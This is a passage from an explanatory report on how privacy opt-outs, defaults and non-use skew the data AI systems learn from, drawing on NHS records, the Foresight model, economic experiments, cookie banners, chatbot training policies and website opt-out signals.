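Far more people believe they have opted out than actually have. According to medConfidential, about 20% say in surveys that they have opted out, though the wording of the question has varied. The true figures are 3.3% for GP data and 5.6% for the national opt-out, so roughly 15% of people are in the data but think they are not.

Because of this confusion, the data are more representative than they would be if patients' wishes were followed. If everyone who believed they had opted out had actually done so, a 20-point gap would produce an error of four points instead of 1.1. medConfidential also reports that close to half of people say they would opt out after hearing a neutral description of the current rules. If they did, the same gap would produce an error of about ten points.

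Errors that large are unlikely. Saying yes to a survey question takes less effort than filling in a form, and even the 2021 campaign moved the national opt-out rate by less than three percentage points. The gap between people who opt out and everyone else would probably shrink too, because a group that included half the population would be more typical than the few determined people who opt out now. However, opt-outs in England have come in bursts after news about government plans or private companies, and the people who opt out in a burst may share a distrust of government or business that would not be apparent from their age and sex.

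### Foresight

Foresight is an AI model trained on the kind of records these opt-outs are meant to control. Researchers at University College London and King's College London built it to predict a patient's next medical event from earlier ones, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says the training data covers about 57 million people and more than ten billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023. It says the breadth of the data helps researchers study minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets often miss.

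The training data left out patients who had refused to share their GP records, according to ZME Science, but that refusal did not cover other sources such as hospital visits and vaccination records. The national opt-out did not apply either. DESIblitz reports that the NHS's reason was that the data were "de-identified", meaning names and other direct identifiers had been removed.

Many of the patients who objected in 2021 had probably set an opt-out that Foresight did not use. They were objecting to a plan involving GP records, but medConfidential says the NHS clearly signposted only the national opt-out. National opt-outs more than doubled, while GP data opt-outs rose by about a quarter.

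Ignoring the national opt-out should have reduced consent bias. With 3.3% of patients missing, a 20-point gap between them and the rest would move an average by about 0.7 points. But for a model like Foresight, errors in associations and in small groups matter more than errors in national averages, and nobody outside the project has the results needed to check either.

In June 2025, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said nobody had told it that GP data collected for Covid research had been used to train the model, and NHS England paused the project (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The next month, medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, that the project had skipped a required review of its use of GP data.

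The project was still paused in 2026. In August its researchers released a paper, which medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* quotes at length in a hostile account. They had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full training dataset, and begun testing its predictions, but had not asked to export any results from the NHS's secure computing system when the project was paused. A new legal direction that year authorised wider reuse of the pandemic GP records, but medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the team had not submitted Foresight for approval.

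Patients who opt out now can't undo earlier training. ZME Science notes that nobody can remove one person's record from a model like this once it is trained, so versions built before the pause still reflect the choices patients had made by then.

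## Do people who take part have different social preferences?

Researchers can use hospital records to find out whether the people missing from a dataset are older or sicker than the rest, but not whether they have different ideas about fairness. Better evidence comes from surveys and economic experiments in which researchers knew how generous or cooperative people were before inviting them to take part. The results conflict. People who answered one US government survey did far more volunteer work than people who didn't, while students who came to laboratory experiments behaved much like other students.

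### Volunteers answer surveys

Every September, the US Census Bureau adds questions about unpaid work for organisations to its large monthly household survey. It picks people for a second survey, on how they spend their time, from households that have completed the first. In *How Social Processes Distort Measurement*, Abraham, Helms and Presser (2008) used this overlap to follow 9,004 people whose volunteering was already on record. About 57% of them answered the second survey.

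Of those who answered, 35.5% had reported volunteering in the past year, compared with 20.1% of those who didn't. The rate for the whole group was 28.9%, so an estimate based only on those who answered would be 6.6 points too high, or nearly a quarter. Multiplying the share of people missing (43%) by the gap between the two groups (15.4 points) gives the same error. Volunteers in both groups gave the same amount of time, about 131 hours a year.

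Fewer than four in ten of the missing people had refused. The others had moved, had no working phone number on file, never picked up, or in a few cases spoke neither English nor Spanish. Among refusers, 23.8% volunteered, compared with about 17% of those who had moved or had no usable number, so refusers were more like the people who answered than most of the others were. If only refusers had been missing, volunteering would have been overestimated by about 2.6 points instead of 6.6.

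Abraham and colleagues attribute the especially low volunteering rates among people the survey couldn't reach to weak ties to the community. This makes the headline figure weaker evidence about consent, since someone who has just moved to a new town may be just as generous but have had fewer chances to volunteer. But the people who refused the survey did have a choice, and their volunteering rate was still 12 points lower than that of the people who agreed to take part.

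Other surveys with lower response rates also found more volunteering. One with an 82% response rate found that 28% of American adults volunteered, one with a 59% response rate found 39%, and a Gallup survey, whose response rate was probably 40% or less, found 49%. These surveys defined volunteering differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. A study that Abraham and colleagues cite used tax records, which don't rely on what people tell interviewers, and found that people who had claimed larger deductions for gifts to charity were more likely to answer a survey about household finances.

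### Wrong levels, sound comparisons

People who answered the second survey volunteered at higher rates than those who did not in all 52 subgroups that Abraham and colleagues examined, including those divided by age, income, education and region. When the researchers held all the recorded traits constant, a gap of about ten percentage points remained. Those traits therefore explained only around a third of the original gap, so reweighting by them would leave most of the error in place.

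Comparisons between groups, on the other hand, came out almost right:

| Group | Volunteering rate, everyone followed | Rate among those who answered | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 25.5% | 31.9% | 6.4 |
| Women | 31.9% | 38.5% | 6.6 |
| Did not finish high school | 17.4% | 24.0% | 6.6 |
| Bachelor's degree | 43.4% | 50.8% | 7.4 |
| Hispanic | 14.8% | 17.6% | 2.8 |
| Neither Hispanic nor Black | 32.1% | 38.7% | 6.6 |

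If the true rates in two groups are $A$ and $B$, and selection raises both by the same amount $b$, the measured difference is

$$(A + b) - (B + b) = A - B.$$

The error cancels out. Women volunteered more than men by 6.4 points in the full group and by 6.6 points among those who answered.

The bias doesn't cancel completely. Selection raised the measured volunteering rate for Hispanic people by only 2.8 points, so the difference between them and people who were neither Hispanic nor Black grew from 17.3 points to 21.1. Abraham and colleagues found that the size of the bias varied significantly with education, income, home ownership, race and age, but never by enough to change their conclusions about which traits are associated with volunteering.

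The false link between anxiety and cancer in the simulation of England's opt-outs is consistent with this, because it depended on the two conditions having an unusual combined effect on who stayed in the data. In the American surveys, volunteering raised the chance of answering by broadly similar amounts in most groups. Other datasets may not show the same pattern.

An AI trained only on the people who answered would correctly learn that graduates volunteer more than people who left school early, but it would overestimate how much both groups volunteer. This kind of error matters for an allocation rule built by averaging, because the rule depends on how much weight people give to others' needs, not just on which groups give them more weight.

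### Experiments that found no difference

Volunteering is only an indirect sign of social preferences, which economists measure more directly with games played for real money. In a trust game, for example, one player chooses how much to send to another, the researcher multiplies it, and the second player chooses how much to send back. In *Is there selection bias in laboratory experiments?*, Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2013) had 1,173 students play a trust game in class and separately invited all of them to a laboratory experiment. Only about 2% declined the classroom game, so the researchers had trust-game results for almost everyone.

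The students who came to the laboratory did not differ significantly from the whole class in their social preferences, but Cleave and colleagues found a difference in attitudes to risk. Women who came were less cautious than women who stayed away, and the opposite was true of men, so combining the sexes would have hidden the difference.

A second study of students reached the same conclusion about generosity using behaviour outside the laboratory. Students who had been more generous in an unrelated appeal for donations were no more likely to take part in experiments.

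Students are a narrow group, so Anderson, Burks and colleagues (2013) studied other adults in *Self-selection and variations in the laboratory measurement of other-regarding preferences*. They compared 92 people recruited by posters in a small Minnesota town with trainee truck drivers at a company's residential school. The researchers approached the trainees on a training day, when anyone who declined would have had to sit in a break room, and 91% agreed. The 1,069 truckers who took part were therefore barely self-selected.

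Everyone played a game in which two people started with $5 each. The first could send all of it or nothing, and the second could then send back any amount from $0 to $5. The researchers doubled whatever either player sent, so two people who sent everything would both double their money, but the second player always earned more by keeping the $5. Anderson and colleagues sorted people by what they would do as the second player. Free riders never sent anything, conditional cooperators sent money only if the first player had, and unconditional cooperators sent money either way. The proportions of the three types did not differ significantly between the townspeople and the truckers.

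This result is good evidence against a large bias but weak evidence against a modest one. With 92 townspeople, the comparison had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap in a type that made up about half of each group. It would probably have detected a difference as big as the one in volunteering, but could easily have missed a difference half that size. The two groups also differed in age, income and education. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for such traits, but some other difference between truckers and townspeople could still have hidden an effect of selection.

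They found a much bigger difference between the townspeople and 100 students they recruited by email. The students were considerably less cooperative, even after adjustment for background. An AI that learned social preferences from student volunteers might therefore underestimate how much the public cares about other people, even if the volunteers were typical students.

### An experiment that did find one

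Psychologists have reported the selection that the economists did not find. In *Who volunteers in psychology experiments?*, Van Lange, Schippers and Balliet (2010) gave Dutch students nine choices about dividing points with a stranger. In one, students could pick 480 points each, 540 for themselves and 280 for the stranger, or 480 for themselves and 80 for the stranger. The researchers called students "prosocial" if they mostly chose the equal division, "individualists" if they mostly took the most for themselves, and "competitors" if they mostly chose the biggest lead over the stranger.

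In the first study, Van Lange and colleagues asked 67 psychology students to sign up for future experiments for the good of the university's research, without mentioning payment. About 93% of the prosocial students left their contact details, compared with 67% of the others. In the second study, they asked 308 psychology and economics students and offered €7 an hour. Among prosocial students, 41% signed up, compared with 37% of individualists and 12.5% of competitors. The difference between prosocial students and individualists was no longer significant, and the researchers suggest that paying people may make samples less biased.

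The studies' own figures give only limited support to that idea. In the first study, prosocial students made up 66% of the class and 73% of those who signed up, so they were overrepresented by seven points. In the second, they made up 47% of the students and 53% of those who signed up, a difference of six points. Money seems to have attracted individualists, but competitors still stayed away, and the total error hardly changed.

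Payment wasn't the only difference between the two studies. About 84% of students signed up when nobody mentioned money and only 36% when the researchers offered it, even though payment should raise sign-ups. Students signed up by leaving a phone number, which is easier than turning up, so neither study shows who would have taken part.

### What could explain the conflict

Other evidence also suggests that payment matters. In an American mail survey that Abraham and colleagues cite, people who were active in their communities were more likely to reply, but only in the half of the sample that hadn't received $5 in advance. Cash gives people a reason to reply even if they don't particularly want to help. Anderson's townspeople received $40 plus their winnings, whereas nearly everyone in the time-use survey answered without being paid.

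But Abeler and Nosenzo (2014), in *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, found no evidence that mentioning payment attracts less generous people. They sent first-year students different versions of an email inviting them to join a pool of people for experiments. Sign-ups fell by two-thirds when the email didn't mention money, and an appeal to help research made no difference. When tested, the students who had signed up were equally prosocial whichever email they had received. Those whose email didn't mention money may still have guessed that experiments pay. The comparison also included only students who joined, so it can't show whether they resembled those who ignored the email.

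The type of request may explain more. Answering an unpaid phone survey is a favour to a stranger, and people who do favours for organisations tend to say yes. For many students, taking part in a laboratory experiment is more like doing a small job. If so, the volunteering gap reflects the similarity between answering a survey and volunteering, and it should be smaller when the request has less to do with helping.

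The populations also differ. Students on a class list are easy to reach and have much in common with each other. A national sample includes people who have moved, people without phones and people who don't speak the interviewer's language, and these groups accounted for much of the error in the volunteering figures.

All three explanations are plausible, and the studies above can't separate them because each study varies several things at once. The evidence for bias is strongest when a broad population is asked for unpaid help and weakest when students are offered paid work. A chatbot's privacy setting doesn't closely match either case. Users are usually paid nothing to share their data, but sharing takes at most one click, so defaults and prices may affect who shares more than generosity does.

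### Why people give their data

Some researchers have studied data sharing itself, usually as data donation, in which people volunteer personal data for the public good. Schnurr, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Data Donations*, describe the practice as still in its early stages, and much of the evidence is about what people say they would do.

Hartl and Schnurr (2025), in *Encouraging Data Donations*, ran a randomised experiment on a representative UK sample. People were more willing to donate when the request emphasised immediate benefits to society, and less willing when it asked for broad consent to future uses. Telling people that others donate had no significant effect. A sense of social duty predicted willingness to donate, while altruism as a general personality trait did not. Concern about privacy lowered willingness.

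*Psychology of personal data donation* (Skatova and Goulding, 2019), an earlier British survey of 1,300 people, found much the same. In it, 54% said they would probably give their supermarket loyalty-card records to health research. Age and sex explained about 1% of the variation in willingness. Adding general measures of altruism and helpfulness raised this to 3%, and adding people's reasons for donating data, chiefly social duty, raised it to 42%.

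The jump is less impressive than it looks because the researchers measured duty with statements about donating this same data, such as whether the person would consider it "a social responsibility to do so". People who agree with that will tend to say they would donate. The 3% figure is more informative for consent bias. It suggests that people who are willing to share are only slightly more altruistic, by their own account, than people who aren't. However, most participants were students recruited through university mailing lists. A fifth of participants dropped out before completing the altruism questions, and the less willing were slightly more likely to drop out.

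A sense of duty could still affect what an AI learns about fairness. People who feel they owe something to the community may believe others do too, and so give more weight to a person's past contributions when dividing a scarce resource. Neither British study tested this. In Skatova and Goulding's data, a sense of duty was only weakly related to a record of helping others, with a correlation of 0.14.

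People's stated willingness to share their data is also an unreliable guide to whether they will share it. Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025), in *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, asked Hungarian internet users how likely they would be to donate their social media data in hypothetical studies. Nine months later, they invited the same people to a real one. Of the 769 who were eligible, 62% consented and 21% donated. The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28. Among people who had given the lowest possible score, 8% donated, compared with 35% of those who had given the highest.

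People's stated willingness to donate their data was strongly linked to their openness to new experiences and their attitudes to privacy. No personality trait predicted whether they actually consented or donated, and education mattered much more than it had for stated willingness. The estimated chance of donating was below 10% for people with the least education and above 30% for those with degrees. Kmetty and Stefkovics suspect that education and age were proxies for technical skill, since donors had to download files from Facebook and Google and upload them to another site.

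This gives some reason to doubt that generosity decides who ends up in the data. When sharing is hard work, ability may matter more than attitudes, and researchers can often record education for everyone. But the personality questions covered broad traits such as agreeableness, and the study didn't measure how people would divide money or other resources. The same is true of both British studies. They support the idea that sharers aren't much more altruistic than non-sharers, but they don't show whether the two groups would choose different allocation rules.

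### Behaving differently for an AI

Even if people who share their data had the same social preferences as everyone else, their data could still mislead, because people may act differently when they know an AI is learning from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested this in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Neither gets anything if the second player rejects it, so rejecting an unfair offer means giving up money to punish the proposer.

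The researchers randomly assigned 110 people to be told that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. Everyone responded to 24 offers ranging from $1 to $6. The people training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers (those of $3 or less). They might just have wanted a more generous opponent later, so a second experiment added a group who were training an AI that only other people would face. That group rejected unfair offers more often than people who weren't training an AI, and about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves.

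Participants were randomly assigned, so the groups contained the same kinds of people and differed only in what the researchers had told them. Selection therefore can't explain the result. Treiman and colleagues had no data on people who would have refused to train an AI, so their experiments can't show whether such people have different preferences.

The change in behaviour can also persist after people stop training an AI. Across five experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, again found that people training an AI rejected more unfair offers. When the researchers invited participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train anything, those who had trained an AI before still rejected more of these offers than those who had not.

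It's less clear that people were trying to teach fairness. In Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences" and might have fallen back on a natural dislike of unfair offers. Later work supports this. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had people train an AI that would respond to offers, including, for some participants, offers they would make in a later session. People rejected low offers, even though accepting them would have earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers too.

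The effect may be weaker outside the laboratory. In the 2023 experiments, a picture of a webcam reminded people in every round that an AI was learning from them. Someone who left a chatbot's training setting on months ago has probably forgotten about it. Being fair also cost participants little, because the researchers paid out one round at 5% of its face value, so turning down a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents.

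Dealing with an AI can itself change behaviour, perhaps in the opposite direction. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people playing five economic games made choices that lowered payoffs more often when their partner was an AI. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues compared offers from an AI with offers from a person and found no such difference. If the effect is real, records of how people treat a chatbot would be a poor guide to how they treat each other, even if everyone agreed to share their data.

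### Measuring both effects at once

A single study could separate selection from changed behaviour. It would need to start with a group in which nearly everyone takes part, like the truckers or the students in class, and proceed in three steps:

1. Everyone responds to a set of ultimatum offers, before anyone mentions AI. This gives a baseline for all of them, which the researchers have permission to analyse but don't use for training.
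2. The researchers ask each person whether an AI may learn from their choices in a second round, and record the answer.
3. Everyone plays again. Among those who agreed, a coin toss decides whose choices will actually train the AI, and the researchers tell each person the result. Nobody who refused trains anything.

The baseline difference between people who agreed and people who refused is a measure of selection. Among people who agreed, the second-round difference between those who were training the AI and those who weren't is a measure of changed behaviour. Because both groups have played before, practice and boredom should affect them equally.

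Keep $m$, $S$ and $N$ as in the basic error formula, with both averages measured at baseline. If $B$ is the change in behaviour caused by training an AI, and nothing else changes between rounds, the training data have an average of $S + B$, and the total error is

$$m\,(S - N) + B.$$

Suppose 40% of people refuse to take part. At baseline, 50% of those who agree would reject an offer of $2, compared with 40% of those who refuse, so the true rejection rate across both groups is 46%. If the rate among those who agree rises to 60% when they are training an AI, the AI learns a rate that is 14 points too high. Selection accounts for four of those points and changed behaviour for ten. The two biases could also partly cancel out, so a dataset could look accurate despite containing both.

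The share of people missing multiplies only the first term, so persuading everyone to share their data would remove the four points but not the behaviour change. That change might grow if the reluctant people reacted more strongly to being watched.

Asking for consent could make people think about AI training and change how they play, whichever way the coin toss goes. The researchers could check this by randomly choosing some people to play both rounds before being asked. They would also need far more participants than most of the experiments above had. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point gap around a 50% rejection rate, each group needs about 400 people. For a five-point gap, each needs about 1,600.

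## How do defaults decide whose behaviour an AI sees?

People who never change a privacy setting leave the decision to whoever chose the default. If they differ from people who change it, the default affects whose data an AI learns from as well as how much data there is. Experiments with Facebook users, people browsing the web and online students show that the way a company asks can change what people share, though none measured views on fairness.

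### Putting a price on Facebook data

Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2025), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, asked 5,028 American Facebook users what they would charge the researchers and advertisers for their data. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook adverts and a survey website, and kept the exact topic out of the invitation so that people who dislike sharing data would not stay away. Each participant priced their profile page, posts, likes, list of friends and followers, and answers to the study's own questionnaire.

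For each item, participants saw a list of prices and answered yes or no to each one. They then typed the lowest price they would accept, or said they would not sell at any price. A computer drew a random offer between $0 and $95, and a sale could go ahead only if the offer was at least the participant's price. Participants knew there was a 2% chance that one of their answers would count for real, which gave them a reason to be honest. Someone who valued her posts at $40 but asked for $60 would miss an offer of $50, and asking for more could never raise the offer.

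The researchers randomly varied the preselected answer and the range of listed prices. Some people found "no" already selected beside every price (opt-in), some found "yes" (opt-out), and some found neither and had to choose. The listed prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. Neither detail changed the terms, since everyone could click a different answer, type any price and receive the same range of offers.

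In Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2024), an opt-out default lowered the prices people asked for their data by 22% compared with opt-in. Showing people a list of lower prices reduced what they asked by 37% compared with a list of higher prices. When all prices above $100 were counted as $100, the two reductions were about $5 and $16, against an average price of about $54.

The cheaper list also raised refusals to sell at any price from 15.5% of answers to 21.2%. Some participants may have resented the low prices, or may have picked "never" to avoid working out a figure. Either way, a request that makes most people more willing to share can also lead a minority to refuse any payment.

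### More data, different people

Younger, poorer and less educated participants asked for less money on average, and the combination of default and price list affected them more. As a result, the version that collected the most data at a given price, which used an opt-out default and the lower-priced list, got much of its data from people who were already likely to sell.

Most of this pattern comes from the price list. The price list had a clearly larger effect on people who put a low value on their data (a correlation of −0.46), while the default's effect was almost unrelated to how much people valued their data (−0.04). The experiment is good evidence that some ways of asking can skew a dataset, but weak evidence that an opt-out default does so by itself.

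Collecting more data can make bias worse or better, depending on how many people already share their data. Suppose a population has 100 poorer and 100 richer people, and 60% of the poorer people but 40% of the richer would give a scarce resource to the neediest person, so true support is 50%. The table shows the support an AI would infer from the data collected through three hypothetical requests.

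| Request | Poorer people who share | Richer people who share | Poorer people as a share of the data | Measured support | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30 | 20 | 60% | 52.0% | 2.0 |
| Persuasive | 60 | 30 | 67% | 53.3% | 3.3 |
| Nearly everyone shares | 95 | 85 | 53% | 50.6% | 0.6 |

The persuasive request yields almost twice as much data as the plain one but a worse sample, because 30 more of the poorer people agree to it and only 10 more of the richer ones. Once most of the poorer people have agreed, any further growth has to come mainly from the richer ones, and the error shrinks.

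Lin and Strulov-Shlain found both effects in their data. They used participants' prices to work out who would sell at each offer from $25 to $90. They then compared the version with the most sellers to the version whose sellers best matched all the participants. The two versions gave very different samples when few people sold. As the share of sellers approached 100%, the samples converged, and the version that collected the most data was often also the least biased.

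Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) report that choosing the best-matched sample cut bias by 46.5% on average and lost only 7.7% of the data. In the 2024 version of the paper, the typical percentage cut in bias was 4.76 times the percentage loss of data. They conclude from this that a company should stop maximising volume unless 1% more data is worth at least 28 times as much to it as 1% less bias. The threshold is so high partly because the company in their model pays every seller, so collecting less data also saves money. Chatbot companies usually pay users nothing for their chats, and without the payments the same calculation gives a threshold of about five.

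"Bias" in these figures means a mismatch in traits such as age, income, education and sex, which Lin and Strulov-Shlain averaged into one index. A sample that is both too old and too poor can look balanced on such an index. The researchers compared sellers with the other participants rather than with the public, and 64% of participants had a degree, nearly twice the national rate. They call the experiment a proof of concept and don't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere.

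A company could reduce the mismatch further by asking different people in different ways. When the researchers split participants into two groups and chose a version of the request for each, they cut bias by 71.4% but got 9.0% less data. To do this, a company would have to press one group to share data and discourage the other from sharing.

People who ask a high price for their data may also differ in what that data contains. Lin (2020), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, could check this because participants gave their personal details before deciding whether a company could have them. Revealing some details would have earned participants more than revealing others. Money alone would lead people with profitable details to share and the rest to refuse, but people's dislike of sharing for its own sake varied so much that those with the most to gain could be the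 ones who held back. Setting those gains aside, the average price for a single detail ranged from $0.14 to $2.37. A representative set of full profiles would have cost as much as $29.72 per person, because a company would also have to persuade the most reluctant people.

### Few people change the setting

Outside experiments, opting out often takes some effort, and few people do it. In 2010 the American advertising industry began to let people opt out of adverts based on their browsing, but they had to do so through a website, which they could reach by clicking a small icon on an advert. In *Consumer Privacy Choice in Online Advertising* (2020), Johnson, Shriver and Du examined records from an exchange where companies buy and sell advertising space. Only 0.23% of the adverts shown in the US went to users who had opted out, even though people express strong concern about privacy in surveys.

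The users who opted out tended to be more technically skilled, and opt-out rates were higher in older and wealthier cities. This fits the Facebook experiment, in which richer people put a higher price on their data, although a city's average income doesn't show which residents opted out. Because so few users opted out, their absence can't bias overall averages much, but many people who worry about privacy were probably still in the data.

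In *Designing Consent*, Lin (2026) used a browser extension to show participants one of six cookie banner designs, chosen at random, as they visited websites over a week. Hiding the "reject" option behind an extra click strongly reduced rejections, but changing the order or colour of the buttons did little. In everyday browsing, closing the banner without choosing was the second most common response, after accepting all cookies. Many participants believed that closing it rejected cookies, but most websites in the US treat it as acceptance. Like the NHS patients who wrongly think they have opted out, these people end up in the data by mistake.

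A prompt can also change the mix of people who share. In an experiment on openHPI, a German platform that offers free online computing courses, a pop-up asked users to complete their profiles. Before the pop-up, 48% of users had filled in at least one of 11 optional fields. A random third saw only the request. Another third also read that their information would help improve courses for the whole community, and the final third read this plus a reassurance about privacy. The two longer messages led to 5.3% and 6.4% more completed fields than the plain request. They also made people 12% more likely to give at least one sensitive detail, such as their employer or education, but didn't clearly increase the share of people who filled in anything.

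The researchers concluded that the data became more diverse, especially with the privacy reassurance. In the group that received it, the proportion of women among users who gave their sex rose by 2.4 percentage points. But among users who gave their education, the proportion with a master's degree rose by 4.8 points and the proportion still at school fell, which doesn't obviously make the data more diverse. The mix shifted in the same direction in all three groups, so the plain request probably accounts for part of the change. The researchers didn't know the true make-up of the platform's users, so they couldn't tell whether the profiles had become more representative.

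Appealing to the public benefit poses another risk for an AI that learns about fairness, because the appeal may work best on public-spirited people. The data could then become more balanced by age and sex but overstate how much people care about others. The openHPI researchers did not measure this.

### Which chats companies train on

Most large chatbot companies still train on chats by default, but King and colleagues found that they differed in whether users could opt out. The table shows their policies in May 2025, updated for Anthropic's change later that year.

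| Chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Lets users opt out |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | Apparently, according to a notice in the chatbot; the written policies don't say | Not specified |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes, after a switch from opt-in | Yes |
| Google Gemini | Yes | Unclear; King and colleagues list an opt-out but also say there is no clear route to one |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route |
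| Microsoft Copilot | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Yes | Yes |

Companies change these policies often, so some of these details may be out of date.

Company rules also exclude people who never made a choice. In 2025 Microsoft said it did not train Copilot on chats from signed-in users under 18. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, and Anthropic didn't accept users under 18 at all. OpenAI left out chats from organisations' accounts unless the organisation opted in, so the training data could include someone's personal chats but not their work chats.

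Microsoft also said it removed names, addresses and sensitive personal details from chats before training. This protects users but may make it harder to check whether the data include enough people who are ill or belong to a minority.

### OpenAI's "representative" sample

Users who opt out of training can be missing even from a sample described as representative. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had an AI sort one message from each by topic, so that no researcher read the messages. The sample, which they describe as representative, left out users who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. It also covered only personal accounts, not those of businesses or schools.

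In describing their sample, Chatterji and colleagues don't say how many users had opted out of training or how those users differed from the rest. If few opted out, the study's broad findings are probably sound. Nearly 80% of conversations were about practical guidance, looking for information or writing, and a few missing users could hardly change that share.

Missing conversations are more likely to distort the figures for rare and sensitive topics. Only 1.9% of messages in the sample were about relationships and personal reflection, the category most likely to include a family quarrel over an inheritance. People may be more inclined to delete such a conversation, or to turn off training beforehand. If 10% of all messages were missing and 6% of those were in this category, the true figure would be 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.3%, and the sample would understate it by almost a fifth. The people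 whose conversations remained might also handle family quarrels differently from those who kept theirs private.

The study also uses data from people who share it to draw conclusions about people who don't. It counts 2.6 billion messages a day from all personal accounts in June 2025, then uses the sample to estimate that 73% of those messages were unrelated to work. The estimate is reasonable only if the excluded users use ChatGPT much as everyone else does.

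OpenAI could test part of that assumption without reading anyone's private messages. Chatterji and colleagues had a second dataset covering all personal accounts, with each user's country, subscription, age group and number of messages. The company could compare these details for users who had opted out and users who hadn't, much as hospitals compare the ages and diagnoses of patients who consent and those who don't. A difference would be a warning, but the groups could still hold different views even if these details matched.

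Even if nobody opted out, a random sample of conversations would give more weight to people who have more of them. In the study, users under 26 sent nearly half of the messages from adults. Training equally on every message would give young adults far more weight than their share of the population warrants.

### People who leave no record

Chatbot data leaves out people who don't use chatbots, whatever the privacy settings. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT and 20% had never heard of it. The share who have never used it has probably fallen since, because use was growing quickly.

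If an AI's decisions affect the whole population, leaving out non-users can cause a much larger error than leaving out people who opt out. If 66% of people are non-users and they differ from users by ten points, the error is 6.6 points. England's health opt-out would cause an error of about one point, even if people who opted out differed from everyone else by 20 points.

Zhou and colleagues surveyed 94 regular users of chatbots and 136 people who rarely or never used them. People without a two-year college degree were nearly three times less likely to be regular users than people with doctorates or professional degrees. People in rural areas were 40% less likely to be regular users than people in cities, and women were 30% less likely than men. The gender gap may not hold more widely. Chatterji and colleagues, who studied far more people, estimated from first names that slightly more than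 half of ChatGPT's active users were women by June 2025. However, their study covered users worldwide and only one chatbot.

The two groups also had different priorities. When Zhou and colleagues asked which tasks mattered most to them, people who rarely or never used chatbots were 60% more likely than regular users to choose caring for others, and more than four times as likely to choose physical tasks. This suggests that a system trained on chats would see less of the experience that might inform a judgement about whether the daughter who nursed her mother should inherit more, though it doesn't show that people who rarely or never use chatbots would give her a larger share.

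This evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues recruited for the survey on a website for paid online studies, where few people are unfamiliar with technology. They report that only 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used a chatbot. Companies that hire such workers to rate a model's answers have the same problem, since the ratings would leave out many of the people who are missing from the chats.

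Many non-users are not refusing to share anything. Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 23 people, many of whom were interested in chatbots but found new technology hard to learn or had nobody to show them how to use it. Such non-users are more like the hospital patients who never answered a consent letter than those who said no.

### When a platform opts out for its users

Defaults can also keep data out of training. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for signals that AI companies should not train on their content. The signal is usually a line in a small file listing which parts of a site automated programs may use. The share of sites that had opted out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These figures cover published pages, not private chats.

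Web platforms and hosting companies, rather than site owners, often made the decision to opt out. Their defaults produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. When a company made the opt-out its default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried the signal, compared with no more than 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

Czech sites opt out of AI training at more than five times the German rate, and a single platform for online shops, Shoptet, accounts for most of the Czech opt-outs. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the signal appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests one software update rather than separate decisions by shop owners. Without Shoptet's signal, the Czech rate would be 0.84%. Lawenda estimates that differences in platforms account for about 90% of the gap between the two countries.

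Some opt-outs probably reflect what owners want. In Poland, Hungary and Germany, files written for a single site were the most common source of opt-outs, though about 43% of such files across the five countries appeared to be computer-generated. Popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as others. Their owners may have more staff to handle opt-outs, or content worth more to AI companies.

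Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". We can infer little about a site owner's views from such a signal, or from its absence on a platform that never adds one. The bias in the data therefore depends on who made the choice. If owners opted out because they distrusted AI, the remaining pages would under-represent people with that view. If a shop platform opts out for its customers, the data lose many small Czech and Slovak shops, whatever their owners believe. Analysts can correct for this second bias more easily, because they can often see which platform a site uses.

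Researchers can't reliably tell what a user chose from whether that user's chats are in the training data. A user whose chats are included may have agreed to it, never noticed the setting or misunderstood it. Another user's chats may be missing because of an employer's contract or an age limit. Comparing everyone in the data with everyone outside it would therefore mix people who made a deliberate choice with people who didn't. To learn whether people who object to sharing have different ideas about fairness, researchers would first need to find out who had made a choice, for example by requiring a random group of users to answer yes or no.

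## How would the missing people change an AI's allocations?

When people are missing from its data, an AI can divide a resource badly for two reasons. It can learn the wrong idea of fairness, because the people who shared their data want something different from everyone else. It can also misjudge who needs what, because people who need help don't appear in its records. Fixing one error doesn't fix the other. If a city asked every resident how to divide a housing fund but looked for need only among users of a phone app, it would have the right rule but still miss people in need who don't use the app.

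### An AI that learned to divide money

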